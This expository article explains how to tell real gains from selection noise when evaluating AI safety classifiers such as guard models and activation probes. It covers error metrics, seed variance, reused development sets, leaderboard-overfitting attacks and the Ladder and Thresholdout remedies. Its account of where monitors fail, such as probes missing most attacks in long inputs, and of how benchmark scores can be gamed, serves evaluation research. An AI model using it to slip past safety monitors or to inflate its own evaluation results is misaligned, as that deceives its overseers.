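# Telling real improvement from selection noise in safety classifiers: reused development sets, single training runs and prospective evaluation

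## What a claimed improvement in a safety classifier means

A safety classifier is a model that labels a request to an AI system, or the system's reply, as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots place one beside the main language model, and their software blocks, refuses or rewrites whatever the classifier flags. Some safety classifiers are guard models, which are separate language models used only for this labelling. Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model group, released one such family, Qwen3Guard, in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Others are probes, which are small classifiers that read the main model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a text. Because the main model computes these numbers anyway, probes need very little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind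 built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

Developers usually present a new safety classifier as better than an older one, often by a small margin. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on its gpt-oss-safeguard models, the larger model scores 82.9% on one public benchmark and an internal OpenAI classifier scores 82.8%, a gap that OpenAI calls statistically insignificant. On a second benchmark, the larger model scores 79.3% and the internal classifier 81.3%. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) compares mixes of training data for a guard model, and their scores differ by one or two points on the benchmarks built for the purpose. Whether a gap of that size reflects a better classifier depends on what the score measures and how the developers arrived at the version they report.

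### From score to verdict

Most safety classifiers produce a number first and a verdict second. The number, or score, rises with the classifier's estimate that the item is unsafe. The threshold is the cut-off above which the software flags the item. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, present a small Russian and English guard model that weighs two possible next words, "safe" and "unsafe", against each other. Its threshold sits at 0.5, so the stronger word wins. On one collection of Russian requests, disguised by tricks such as typing in the wrong keyboard layout, the guard produced these counts:

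| | Flagged as unsafe | Passed as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 2,402 | 354 | 2,756 |
| Safe requests | 475 | 3,124 | 3,599 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe items that the classifier flags, here 475 / 3,599 = 0.132. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful items that it misses, 354 / 2,756 = 0.128. Recall is one minus the FNR, or 0.872. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 2,402 / 2,877 = 0.835. F1, the usual headline number, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

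F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.853

That calculation leaves out the 3,124 safe requests that passed correctly, so F1 depends heavily on the share of harmful items. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that answers "unsafe" to everything. Its F1 is 2π / (1 + π), where π is the share of harmful items. On R-Judge, a benchmark of AI agents' activity records with π = 0.527, that F1 is 0.690, higher than the scores of five real models. On the requests in the table it would be 0.605. If the guard kept the same two error rates but only one request in a hundred were harmful, its F1 would drop from 0.853 to about 0.12, because false alarms on safe requests would far outnumber correct flags.

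FPR and FNR do not have this problem, since each uses only one class of item, but measuring both requires both classes. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) found that every public benchmark they had gathered for evaluation contained only harmful prompts. These benchmarks could not be used to measure FPR, so the researchers set aside 600 harmless prompts of their own.

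AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a classifier's performance without fixing a threshold. The curve plots recall against FPR at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly drawn harmful item scores higher than a randomly drawn safe one. A classifier that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. Computing AUROC requires every item's score, so the table above, which gives only one point on the curve, is not enough. Oblakov and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.973 on their Russian robustness data and 0.888 on an English benchmark. They infer that the guard's weakness in English comes partly from how it ranks items, which changing the threshold would not fix.

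A deployed classifier needs a threshold, and changing it can look like an improvement. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ran 14 guards over 79,331 items, including a Qwen guard with a middle label, "controversial". When they counted that label as unsafe instead of safe, the guard's recall rose from 46.75% to 83.97%, its precision fell from 89.12% to 68.79%, and it moved from tenth place to first in a ranking by recall. The weights and the items were the same. Using the customary threshold of 0.5 is also a choice that affects scores. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), F1 for two well-known guards peaks at a threshold near 0.1.

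A claim of higher recall therefore means little until both classifiers run at a comparable FPR. Developers set the threshold in different ways. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set several of Anthropic's classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted average of error rates in which a false alarm rate on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss rate on attacks.

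### How one development set comes to judge dozens of versions

By convention, developers fit a model's weights to training data, choose between versions on a development set (many papers say "validation set"), and evaluate the chosen version on a test set. A dataset's role depends on how people use it, whatever it is called. When Cunningham and colleagues averaged pairs of classifiers, they picked the weighting that minimised successful attacks on the test set, so the test set served as a development set for that decision. This seems to have made little difference for their best pair, since they found equal weights nearly as good. Google's *Datasets*, a lesson in its machine-learning course, warns that validation and test sets "wear out" with repeated use. This happens through adaptive reuse, in which developers look at a score, change something because of it, and score the new version on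 the same items.

The number of versions grows quickly even in ordinary development. Suppose a team trains a classifier on each of four data mixes, with three seeds per mix. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. If the team also saves five checkpoints per run (copies of the model at intervals during training), it has 60 candidates before changing the prompt or the threshold.

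Kramár and colleagues are unusually open about how many options they tried. They trained each probe design in their main comparison with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss. They tried eight alternative prompts for the language models used as a comparison, saw no significant improvement, and kept the original. They also ran AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the versions that score well. It evaluated about 2,500 probe designs by validation error. The search closed roughly half the gap in test error between the starting design and the best they thought possible, so some of the improvement was real. But they believe that a large early drop in the search's error curve came from "climbing randomness", because some seeds happened to suit the metric. The winning designs improved less on test data than on validation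 data.

The choice of threshold also adds options. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which treats "controversial" items as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats them as safe. For its largest guard, Qwen reports an average F1 of 90.0 over seven English prompt benchmarks and notes that the average uses the better mode on each one. In a single mode, the same guard averages 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), below the 87.0 of a competitor in the same table. Much of the gain from switching modes probably comes from the benchmarks disagreeing about what counts as harmful, so that each mode suits some of them, rather than from luck. But an operator has to pick a mode before seeing any labels.

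### A better model or a better recipe

A claim that a new safety classifier is better can mean that one trained model makes fewer errors than another, or that the new recipe (the data, architecture and training settings) tends to produce better models than the old one. An operator who downloads a classifier and runs it cares about the specific model. A team that will retrain every few months, or a researcher who wants to borrow the idea, needs to know whether the recipe is better.

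Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, showed that two trained models can differ significantly even when the approach behind them is the same. For each of seven text-labelling tasks, such as finding names in news articles, they trained the same network 100,000 times, changing only the random numbers. They split the runs into two groups and treated the groups as rival approaches. When they compared single runs from each group, 10.7% to 34.5% of pairs differed significantly at the 5% level, depending on the task. Comparing the best of 50 runs from each group, chosen on development data, lowered this only slightly, to between 9.4% and 29.1%.

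The test was a valid way to check whether two models differ, and they often did. The mistake is to conclude from this that their training recipes differ, when the recipes were identical. These were small networks of an older kind, so the percentages may not hold for a guard fine-tuned from a modern language model, but the same reasoning applies.

Oblakov and colleagues ran their training recipe with three seeds and got a mean F1 of 0.844 on the disguised requests, with a standard deviation of 0.011. They released the model from the first run, without choosing it for its score, and it scores 0.852 under the same scoring set-up. Anyone who retrains the recipe should still expect something nearer 0.844. In their overall ranking, their guard leads the next one by 0.0012, and they warn readers not to treat an ordering that close as stable.

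Testing a claim about a model requires fresh items, meaning items that played no part in training or in choosing the version. Testing a claim about a recipe also requires training each recipe with several seeds. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues compare two recipes that differ only in their data, one restricted to commercially licensed sources, and reason that any difference in scores must come from the data. That follows only if chance variation in training is too small to produce the difference, which repeated runs can test.

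A recipe may also include choosing which trained model to keep. Kramár and colleagues compare whole procedures, such as training with 100 seeds and keeping the model that does best on validation data. They resample their recorded runs to see how often one procedure beats another on test data. Their selected design beat the simple linear probes in every resample, but beat AlphaEvolve's design in 51% of them.

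### Five parts of an observed gain

Suppose a team reports that its new classifier beats the old one by two points. That number is a sum:

observed gain = true gain + selection noise + seed effect + sampling error + difference between test data and use

The true gain is the new recipe's average advantage over the old one on the items the classifier will process in use. An observed gain of two points could be two points of true gain, with the other terms cancelling out, or half a point of true gain and one and a half points from the other terms. The total is the same in both cases, so each term needs its own kind of evidence.

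Selection noise is the part of the winning score that comes from picking a version that did well by chance on that data. It almost always raises the score, and it grows with the number of versions tried, roughly as the expected maximum of that many noisy scores. A baseline that the team ran once, unmodified, gets no such increase. Rescoring the frozen winner and the baseline on items that weren't used to choose the winner removes selection noise, and experiments that vary only the selection rule show how large it can get.

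The seed effect is how far the two trained models differ from what their recipes produce on average. Researchers can measure it by retraining both recipes with new seeds. If a claim is only about the trained model, the seed effect counts as part of the true gain, because the operator keeps that model's weights even if they came from a lucky seed.

Sampling error comes from the chance selection of items in a finite set. It lowers a score as often as it raises it and shrinks as the set grows, and a confidence interval describes its likely size. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, according to ExecutiveGov. Sampling items adds error only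 to the estimate for the wider population, which is the accuracy a buyer of a safety classifier wants to know.

The last term arises because a classifier can improve on the kind of data a team tests it on without improving on the kind it receives in use. Kramár and colleagues used short inputs both to train a standard attention probe and to set its threshold. The probe missed 10% of attacks in short inputs and 88% of attacks in very long inputs. Only data that come from actual use, or resemble it, provide information about this term.

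A lower score on new data often reflects both the removal of selection noise and a change in the kind of items tested. Oblakov and colleagues held back a set until their model was final, but its composition differs from that of their development sets, so they do not treat the result as a direct estimate of selection bias.

What a data set can say about a gain depends on who could score on it, and when.

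| Data | Who can score on it, and when | Example | What remains mixed with the true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Developers, as often as they like during development | ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot queries that OpenAI, Qwen and Oblakov and colleagues all report on | All four other terms |
| Sealed | Nobody until the classifier is final, then once | The set that Oblakov and colleagues held back | Seed effect, sampling error, difference from use |
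| Prospective | Nobody beforehand, because the items arise after developers have frozen the classifier, threshold and analysis | Closest here: a month of live traffic in Cunningham and colleagues | Seed effect, sampling error, any later change in use |

Someone other than the developer can keep the test data hidden. The PYMNTS article *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a scheme, announced in July 2026, in which NIST scores submitted models on data that their developers cannot access.

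Prospective data are harder to find, and the nearest examples fall short. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) took test items for six new threats from a production system's traffic and kept them separate from the examples that seeded training. The items are new to the guardrail, but its developers had already identified the threats. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system in the background on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. False alarms therefore made up at most 0.05% of queries. The run gives no FNR, because counting misses would require labels for the traffic that was not flagged.

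## How choosing by score inflates the score

The size of selection noise is easy to calculate when all of a team's versions are equally good. Suppose every version of a guard model has a true recall of 0.85, and the development set holds 500 harmful prompts. Sampling error will make each version's score differ slightly from 0.85, typically by about one standard error, which is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 500) = 0.016. If the team scores one version once, the expected error is zero.

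Now suppose the team trains 20 versions, each with a true recall of 0.85, and keeps the one with the highest score. Treat each version's luck as independent for the moment, and write each score as 0.85 + 0.016 × Z, where Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The winner's score contains the largest of the 20 draws. If Φ(x) is the chance that one draw falls below x, then Φ(x)^K is the chance that all K draws do, and the average of the largest draw follows from that:

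κ(K) = ∫ x · K · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(K−1) dx

Here φ is the normal density. For K = 20 the integral is 1.87, so the expected best score is 0.85 + 1.87 × 0.016 = 0.880. Even though all the versions are equally good, the winner's score overstates its true performance by 0.030 on average.

| Versions tried | κ | Expected inflation with 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.019 |
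| 20 | 1.87 | 0.030 |
| 60 | 2.32 | 0.037 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.052 |

Choosing among five versions already produces more than a third of the inflation that choosing among a thousand would, so even a team that tried only a handful should expect an inflated score. A common shortcut replaces κ with √(2 ln K), but Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that this works only for large K. For four versions, it gives 1.67 instead of the correct 1.03. Halving the inflation takes four times as many prompts.

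### Versions that share their mistakes

Versions of one guard model usually miss many of the same prompts, so their scores rise and fall together. Let r be the correlation between any two of the scores and s the standard error. Each score's error then has a part common to all versions, with variance r·s², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − r)·s². The common part moves every version by the same amount. It has no influence on which version wins, and it averages zero. Only the separate parts inflate the winner:

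expected inflation = κ(K) × s × √(1 − r)

With r = 0.75, the best of 20 is 0.015 too high instead of 0.030.

A team can work out r by counting disagreements. If two versions with the same recall p give different verdicts on a share d of the n harmful prompts, then r = 1 − d / (2p(1 − p)), and s × √(1 − r) simplifies to √(d / 2n). The best score is therefore inflated less when the versions are more alike. If versions disagree on 10% of the 500 prompts, r is 0.61 and the best of 20 scores 0.019 too high. Checkpoints from a single training run might disagree on only 2%, which would reduce the inflation to 0.008.

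Public leaderboards also inflate the top score. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark on which 173 AI systems had attempted the same 500 software tasks. Two systems tied for first place with 79.2%. By repeatedly resampling the tasks and re-ranking the systems, the researchers estimated that this score was 0.9 percentage points too high. If the systems had been equally good and their luck independent, the formula would give nearly 5 points, so correlation and real differences in quality remove most of the inflation. Even so, 7 of the 13 increases in the leading score in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues also note that private benchmarks have the same bias, because it comes from ranking noisy scores, whether or not anyone has seen the questions.

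### How much of the winning margin is real

Real versions do differ in quality. Let t be the standard deviation of true quality across the versions, and let s now stand for the noise that they do not share. A version's score differs from the average score partly because the version is better or worse and partly because it was lucky or unlucky. If both parts follow normal distributions, the share of a winning margin that one should expect to be real is

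t² / (t² + s²)

If t = 0.005, so that most versions lie within half a point of the average, and s = 0.016, the share is 0.000025 / 0.000281, or about 9%. The winner of 20 would typically lead the average by 0.031, and about 0.003 of that lead would remain on new prompts. Picking the winner is still sensible, since it is probably slightly better than a version picked at random, but its score is likely to overstate how well it will do on new prompts.

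The rule is sensitive to both inputs. If the versions disagree on 10% of the prompts, the unshared noise is 0.010 and the real share rises to 20%. With evidence equivalent to 5,000 independent prompts per version, s falls to 0.005 and about half the margin is real. Simulations in *Valuing Winners* (2026) also show that the bias is largest with small samples, high noise and near-ties, and small when one candidate is clearly better. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves a related result, that selection bias is never larger when candidates truly differ than when they are equally good.

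Hu and Tang tested the shrinkage rule on real candidates. They had Qwen language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by topic, and scored every rewrite on a set of 600 items. They split the items in two, chose the best rewrite of each round on one part, and measured its lead over the other rewrites on both parts. Across nine set-ups and selection sets of 8 to 256 items, the rule's predictions of the real share of the lead were off by 0.064 on average. The rule overestimated this share where a few rewrites had failed catastrophically, because such failures widen the spread of true quality without separating the good candidates from each other. A guard team that estimates t from a pool with a few broken training runs would make the same error.

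Selection can also inflate the score when a team tests only one change. Suppose the team keeps the change only if the measured score goes up, but the change actually lowers the true score by one standard error of the measured difference. Hu and Tang calculate that, when such a change passes, its measured effect is on average 1.53 standard errors too high. With 500 prompts and 10% disagreement, the standard error of the difference is 0.014. The team would then adopt the harmful change about one time in six, and in those cases would record an average gain of 0.007 when the true effect is a loss of 0.014.

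### Two histories behind the same report

Suppose that an old guard has a recall of 0.85, and that two teams each claim to have improved on it.

- Team A tries 20 versions, none of them any better than the old guard. Its best version scores 0.88, and the team reports that one.
- Team B tries a single new version, whose true recall is 0.88. It scores 0.88, and the team reports it.

Each team reports a recall of 0.88 for its new classifier, up from 0.85, on 500 harmful prompts with one training seed. Each can give the same 95% confidence interval, roughly 0.85 to 0.91. A reader who has only the report cannot tell whether the true gain is zero or 0.03, and no statistical method can help, because the reports contain the same numbers.

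A significance test does not by itself correct for this selection. If the old guard's recall is known exactly, a version with no true gain has about a 3% chance of scoring 0.88 or more, and Team B could fairly call its result significant. But if chance affects each of Team A's 20 versions independently, there is about a 46% chance that at least one scores that high. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) notes more generally that standard significance levels do not account for all the analyses a researcher could have carried out or left out.

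The development log would help a great deal in judging whether a gain is real. Team A's log would contain 20 scores scattered around 0.85 with a spread of about 0.016, which is what chance alone produces. The estimated spread in true quality would therefore be close to zero, and under the shrinkage rule almost none of the margin would count as real improvement. Team B's log would contain a single entry. But the log has to include everything the team might have kept, including checkpoints, thresholds and prompt wordings. Even a complete log only changes the odds that a gain is real. A third team could try 20 versions and find one that really is 0.03 better, and its log might look much like Team A's, with one high score.

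Fresh prompts provide a more direct test. On prompts that neither team used, Team A's classifier should fall back to about 0.85 and Team B's should stay near 0.88. The test needs enough prompts to detect the difference. If the old and new classifiers disagree on 10% of 500 fresh prompts, the standard error of the gap between their scores is 0.014, so Team B's gain would be only about two standard errors. With 2,000 prompts, it would be about four.

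Retraining with new seeds tests the recipe, but the results can mislead if the team scores the new models on the same development prompts. Suppose Team A's 20 versions each used a different wording of the guard's instructions, and the winning wording happened to suit several borderline prompts in the development set. A model retrained with that wording may well get the same prompts right. Its score would look reproducible but would still be little evidence of how the model handles other prompts.

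### When earlier scores shape later versions

So far, Team A's versions could all have existed before anyone saw a score. That case is comparatively harmless, even with many versions. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from the standard bound. If k classifiers are fixed independently of n test items, the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). Keeping every score within 0.02 with 95% confidence takes about 8,400 items for 20 versions and about 14,100 for 2,000. The number of items needed grows with the logarithm of k, so a hundredfold increase in versions requires less than twice the data.

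The bound assumes that each classifier is independent of the test items. It fails under adaptive reuse because earlier scores on those items influence each new classifier. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists everyday practices that have this effect, including tuning training settings, selecting input features and deciding when to stop training. A developer can do any of these in good faith and without access to the labels.

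Blum and Hardt devised an attack that shows how much choosing by score can inflate the score in the worst case. A slightly stronger variant is easy to follow by hand. Suppose each of 1,000 items is labelled "safe" or "unsafe" by a coin toss, so no classifier can do better than 50% on new items of this kind. The attacker sees only scores, never the labels.

1. The attacker submits 100 lists of random guesses. Each list scores close to 50%, typically within 1.6 points.
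2. If a list scores below 50%, the attacker flips every guess in it, which turns 49% into 51%. The lists now average about 51.3%.
3. For each item, the attacker takes the majority vote of the 100 lists. On average 51.3 of the 100 votes are right, with a standard deviation of 5, so the majority is right about 60% of the time.

On new coin-flip labels, the same procedure scores 50%. (In Blum and Hardt's original version the attacker throws away the below-average lists instead of flipping them, which gives about 57%.)

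Each list carries a very small amount of information about the hidden labels, and voting adds these amounts together. Simply choosing the best list wastes nearly all of it:

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote after flipping | Either one on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

When k submissions are scored on a test set of n examples, the inflation from choosing the best grows with √(log k / n), and the inflation from the voting attack grows with √(k / n). To keep the voting attack's inflation below a fixed level, the test set has to grow in proportion to the number of submissions.

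Rounding the scores does little to prevent the attack. Blum and Hardt show that it works as long as the rounding is finer than about 1/√n, which is 0.016 for 4,000 labels. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, rounded scores to five decimal places at the time. In their simulation with 4,000 leaderboard labels and 8,000 others, the final submission scored far above chance on the leaderboard but remained at chance on the other 8,000.

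Safety classifiers are unusually vulnerable to this inflation because they typically sort items into only two classes. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) prove in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the worst-case bias from reusing a test set shrinks as the number of classes grows. With two classes, an attacker who knows that a guess is wrong also knows the right answer. A guard model that names the category of harm gets no benefit from the extra classes if the benchmark scores only its safe-or-unsafe verdict.

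Few guard developers submit random guesses, but a developer who averages the versions that did well on the development set is running a mild form of the same vote. The usual routine of keeping a change if the score rises is milder still, and it partly limits its own inflation. Hu and Tang note that the error in a measured gain is the new version's luck minus the current version's luck. Once a lucky version is in place, later versions have to beat its inflated score, which keeps out some harmful changes and may keep out some good ones too. Because each error is a difference, the errors in a chain of accepted gains add up to the last version's luck minus the starting version's. Ten recorded gains of half a point therefore don't each include a separate bonus from picking the best of several versions, but their sum can still be mostly luck.

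### Hidden sets that reveal less

Since the damage comes from what the scores reveal, one remedy is to reveal less. Dwork and colleagues designed a reusable holdout, a hidden dataset that developers can consult many times through an intermediary program called Thresholdout. The program has access to an open dataset and the hidden one, and it starts with a budget B. For each version that a developer submits, it does the following:

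1. It computes the version's average score on the open set and on the hidden set.
2. It compares the gap between the two with a threshold, such as 0.01, after adding a little random noise to the comparison.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, it returns the open-set score. The developer learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the gap is above the threshold, it returns the hidden-set score plus random noise and takes one unit from the budget.
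5. When the budget is gone, it stops answering.

The noise makes the program differentially private, which means that replacing any single hidden item would barely change the probabilities of its answers. The answers therefore reveal little about the quirks of the hidden set, so a version built from them performs about equally well on that set and on new data. The number of hidden items needed grows with the logarithm of the number of queries and roughly with the square root of B. Queries therefore require few extra items when the open score is close to the hidden score, and more when it isn't.

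If the training data served as the open set in this design, a guard model would use up the budget almost immediately, because a fine-tuned language model often scores far better on its own training data than on anything else. Dwork and colleagues remark that any source of provisional estimates will do, so an ordinary open development set could serve instead. The budget would then fall only when the development score diverged from the hidden one.

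Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder, reports only the best result so far instead of scoring every submission. Suppose the best error rate on the hidden set is 0.15 and the step size is 0.01. If the developer submits a version with an error rate of 0.145, it doesn't beat the record by more than a step, so the developer sees 0.15 again and can't tell whether the new version was slightly better or much worse. If the next version has an error rate of 0.136, it does beat the record by more than a step, so the Ladder rounds that rate to the nearest step and reports 0.14.

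The proof that this works is mostly counting. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so with a step of 0.01 the record can fall only about 100 times, and each time it can take only about 100 values. That limits how many sequences of replies a developer could receive, and so how many classifiers the replies could lead to. One can then treat these classifiers as a long list fixed in advance and apply the ordinary bound. The resulting error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3) and depends only logarithmically on the number of submissions.

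Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder that avoids the awkward choice of a step size in advance. It announces a new record only when the improvement exceeds one standard error of the item-by-item difference between the two classifiers. If they disagree on 10% of 500 harmful prompts, a new guard would have to improve recall by more than 0.014. In a simulated voting attack tailored to this version, the error was no larger than expected from the best of k random submissions. The Ladder thus stops the rapid growth in error that voting causes, but it does not remove the ordinary inflation from picking the best of 20, which appears even when no submission depends on earlier scores.

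Later work found weaknesses in the Ladder and ways to improve it. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, attacked it on small simulated datasets with about 40 leaderboard samples and 1,000 input variables, none related to the outcome. Their attacker submitted one model per variable, noted which submission last moved the record, kept that variable and repeated the process. After ten rounds the leaderboard showed a squared error of about 0.4, where a model with no predictive ability should get about 1. A guard's development set can easily contain as few as 40 items in a single category of harm. Their fix was to announce an average over random resamples of the leaderboard data, which makes the record less exact. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, added random noise to the comparison and to the announced score, and proved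 that the error then shrinks as n^(−0.4). No method that always announces something close to the actual score can beat n^(−1/3).

In the worst case, keeping the error below ε requires the following number of items, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

| What developers see | Which scores are reliable | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| All scores, for k versions fixed in advance | All | log k / ε² |
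| All scores, with each version free to depend on earlier ones | All | At least k / ε² |
| Thresholdout with budget B | All, until the budget runs out | √B × log k / ε² |
| The Ladder | The best so far | log k / ε³ |
| Hardt's noisy Ladder | The best so far | log k / ε^2.5 |

Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.10 over 100 submissions, with 95% confidence, takes about 40,000 hidden items under the Ladder's proof (with a step size of 0.05) and about 14 million under Thresholdout's (with a budget of ten). Both methods seem to do much better in simulations than their proofs guarantee, but a guard team can't cite the theorems as evidence that 500 hidden prompts are enough.

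### Many criteria, many records

The Ladder also suggests why ordinary reuse might be safer than the voting attack implies. Blum and Hardt observe that developers who react only when a new version scores well above the previous best are in effect running the Ladder. If so, results on reused benchmarks should remain fairly reliable, and replications on new data have found that rankings of image classifiers largely stay the same.

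*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) argues that this protection depends on having a single ranking. With one ranking, records are rare, and each new one makes the next harder to achieve. With several criteria, a version can set a record under one weighting while being mediocre under the others. The paper's smallest example has two criteria, which could stand for a guard's FPR and FNR. Three guards arrive in turn with error rates of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). The second is the best so far if the two errors count equally, with an average error of 0.4 against 0.5 for the first. The third is the best so far if only missed attacks count. Each guard set a record under some weighting when it arrived, so a leaderboard that supports every weighting has to reveal something about each.

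Their theorem covers the case where users may ask for the best model under any weighted average of d criteria, and developers adapt to the answers over k submissions. For a fixed number of criteria, the test set needed for a given accuracy still grows only with log k, but the multiplier on log k can grow exponentially with d. Once d reaches some constant times log k, the required size becomes proportional to √k, the same as for answering k arbitrary adaptive questions about the data, so the Ladder no longer has any advantage. Announcing only which model is best, without its score, does not avoid this.

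The theorem does not give a numerical value for that constant, so a team cannot use it to tell whether ten criteria are already too many. The theorem also applies to users who mix the criteria freely. If they instead compare models on one criterion at a time, the number of possible records grows only in proportion to d, and the requirement reaches √k only when there are about as many criteria as submissions.

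Allouah and Duchi tested whether this matters at realistic sizes by attacking archived results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. They picked two existing models with complementary strengths and created thousands of "routers", each of which assigns every prompt to one of the two models by a random rule fixed in advance. They submitted the same routers under two feedback regimes. In the scalar regime, the attacker saw a score only when a router set a new overall record. In the Pareto regime, the attacker saw a router's score on each task unless some earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. The attacker then combined the promising routers by majority vote and submitted the result.

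A "false winner" is a final router that ranks first among the genuine models on the reused items but not on held-out items. Over 250 random splits of each benchmark, the rates were:

| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused items | Genuine models | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 68 | 0.932 | 0.560 |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 33 | 0.884 | 0.760 |
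| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 14 | 0.992 | 0.008 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 7 | 1.000 | 0.612 |
| Average | | | | 0.952 | 0.485 |

None of the final routers ranked first on held-out items in any trial. The mechanism is clearest on HELM Lite, where the attacker almost never saw a random router's score under scalar feedback because almost none of these routers set an overall record. Under Pareto feedback, the attacker saw about 13,000 of these scores. The high scalar rate on LiveBench may be partly due to its small size, since with 204 reused items even a few visible record scores reflect a lot of luck.

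Requiring larger improvements before releasing a profile reduced the problem but did not solve it. On HELM Capabilities, with a minimum margin of half a percentage point under some weighting, the false-winner rate was still 66.8% under Pareto feedback, compared with 8.4% under scalar feedback. Much larger margins began to hide real improvements.

The 0.952 figure comes from a deliberate attack, so it doesn't estimate the share of real benchmark leaders that are false. The attacker made 32,768 submissions on three of the benchmarks and 2,048 on LiveBench, chose the two models because their errors complemented each other, and cared only about rank. Two of the benchmarks had 14 or fewer genuine models to beat. Allouah and Duchi say their results leave open how often ordinary model development encounters this weakness. Finding out would require tracing which comparisons guided later models and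 then testing whether the gains persist on fresh data. Their experiments do undermine the argument that multi-criteria benchmarks must be safe because single-score ones have held up.

Guard models are judged on multiple criteria. Seven benchmarks with both harmful and safe items, the number in Qwen's English prompt average, give 14 error rates for each version, even without a breakdown by category of harm, language or type of attack. A developer who searches such a table for any improvement is using many rankings at once, and nearly every version will be the best at something. Fixing a single weighting before development starts, such as the weighted error that Kramár and colleagues minimised, restores a single ranking, but only while the developers let that number guide them. If they also read the full table after each run and build the next version around it, they are using many rankings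 again.

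## Experiments that change only the selection rule or the random seed

The formula for selection noise works only if real scores meet its assumptions. Researchers can check this by holding the data and the candidate models fixed and changing only the selection rule or only the training seed.

In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) ran a clean procedure and a leaky one on each of 2,047 datasets, using the same data splits for both, and recorded the difference in AUROC. Each dataset is a table of cases and their measurements, with one of two labels to predict for each case. The median dataset has about 1,900 rows, and the largest has nearly 950,000.

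The main selection experiment used a pool of 19 model configurations: nine random forests, five logistic regressions and five decision trees. The leaky procedure drew k configurations at random, scored them on the test data and kept the best. The clean procedure picked one configuration at random and scored it by five-fold cross-validation, which tests it on each fifth of the data after training on the other four.

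| Configurations tried (k) | Leaky minus clean AUROC | Datasets where leaky scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.021 | 20% |
| 2 | −0.002 | 33% |
| 5 | +0.022 | 84% |
| 10 | +0.040 | 92% |
| 19 | +0.044 | 92% |

Choosing among ten configurations on test data raised the score by 0.040 on average, and the score rose on nearly every dataset. Roth had assigned half of the datasets to a confirmation set beforehand, and the effect there was almost the same.

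Part of the 0.040 gain is real, however. The best of ten configurations is usually better than one picked at random, so a developer who chose on separate data would also have beaten Roth's baseline. The way the gain grows with k can't separate real improvement from selection noise, because the best of k draws rises along the same curve whether the draws differ in luck or in quality. To isolate selection noise, Roth would have had to compare the winning configuration's original score with its score on fresh rows.

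At k = 1, each side has only one configuration and there is nothing to select, so the difference should be zero. Instead it is −0.021, or 0.56 standard deviations across 2,047 datasets, which is about 25 standard errors from zero. Some systematic difference between the two procedures seems to lower the leaky score, although Roth attributes the result to noise. If it lowers the score by the same amount at every k, the effect of choosing among ten is nearer 0.061 than 0.040. A related experiment, which screened up to 11 algorithms on test data, has a similar problem. The gain was 0.013 whether the screen contained one algorithm, five or eleven, even though a screen of one can't select anything.

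### Changing nothing but the seed

Varying only the seed gives a cleaner test, because the runs should have nearly the same true quality. Roth trained a random forest with up to 100 seeds on 1,965 datasets and compared the best score with the average. If the scores differ only by luck, the best should exceed the average by κ times the standard deviation between seeds, where κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws and K is the number of seeds.

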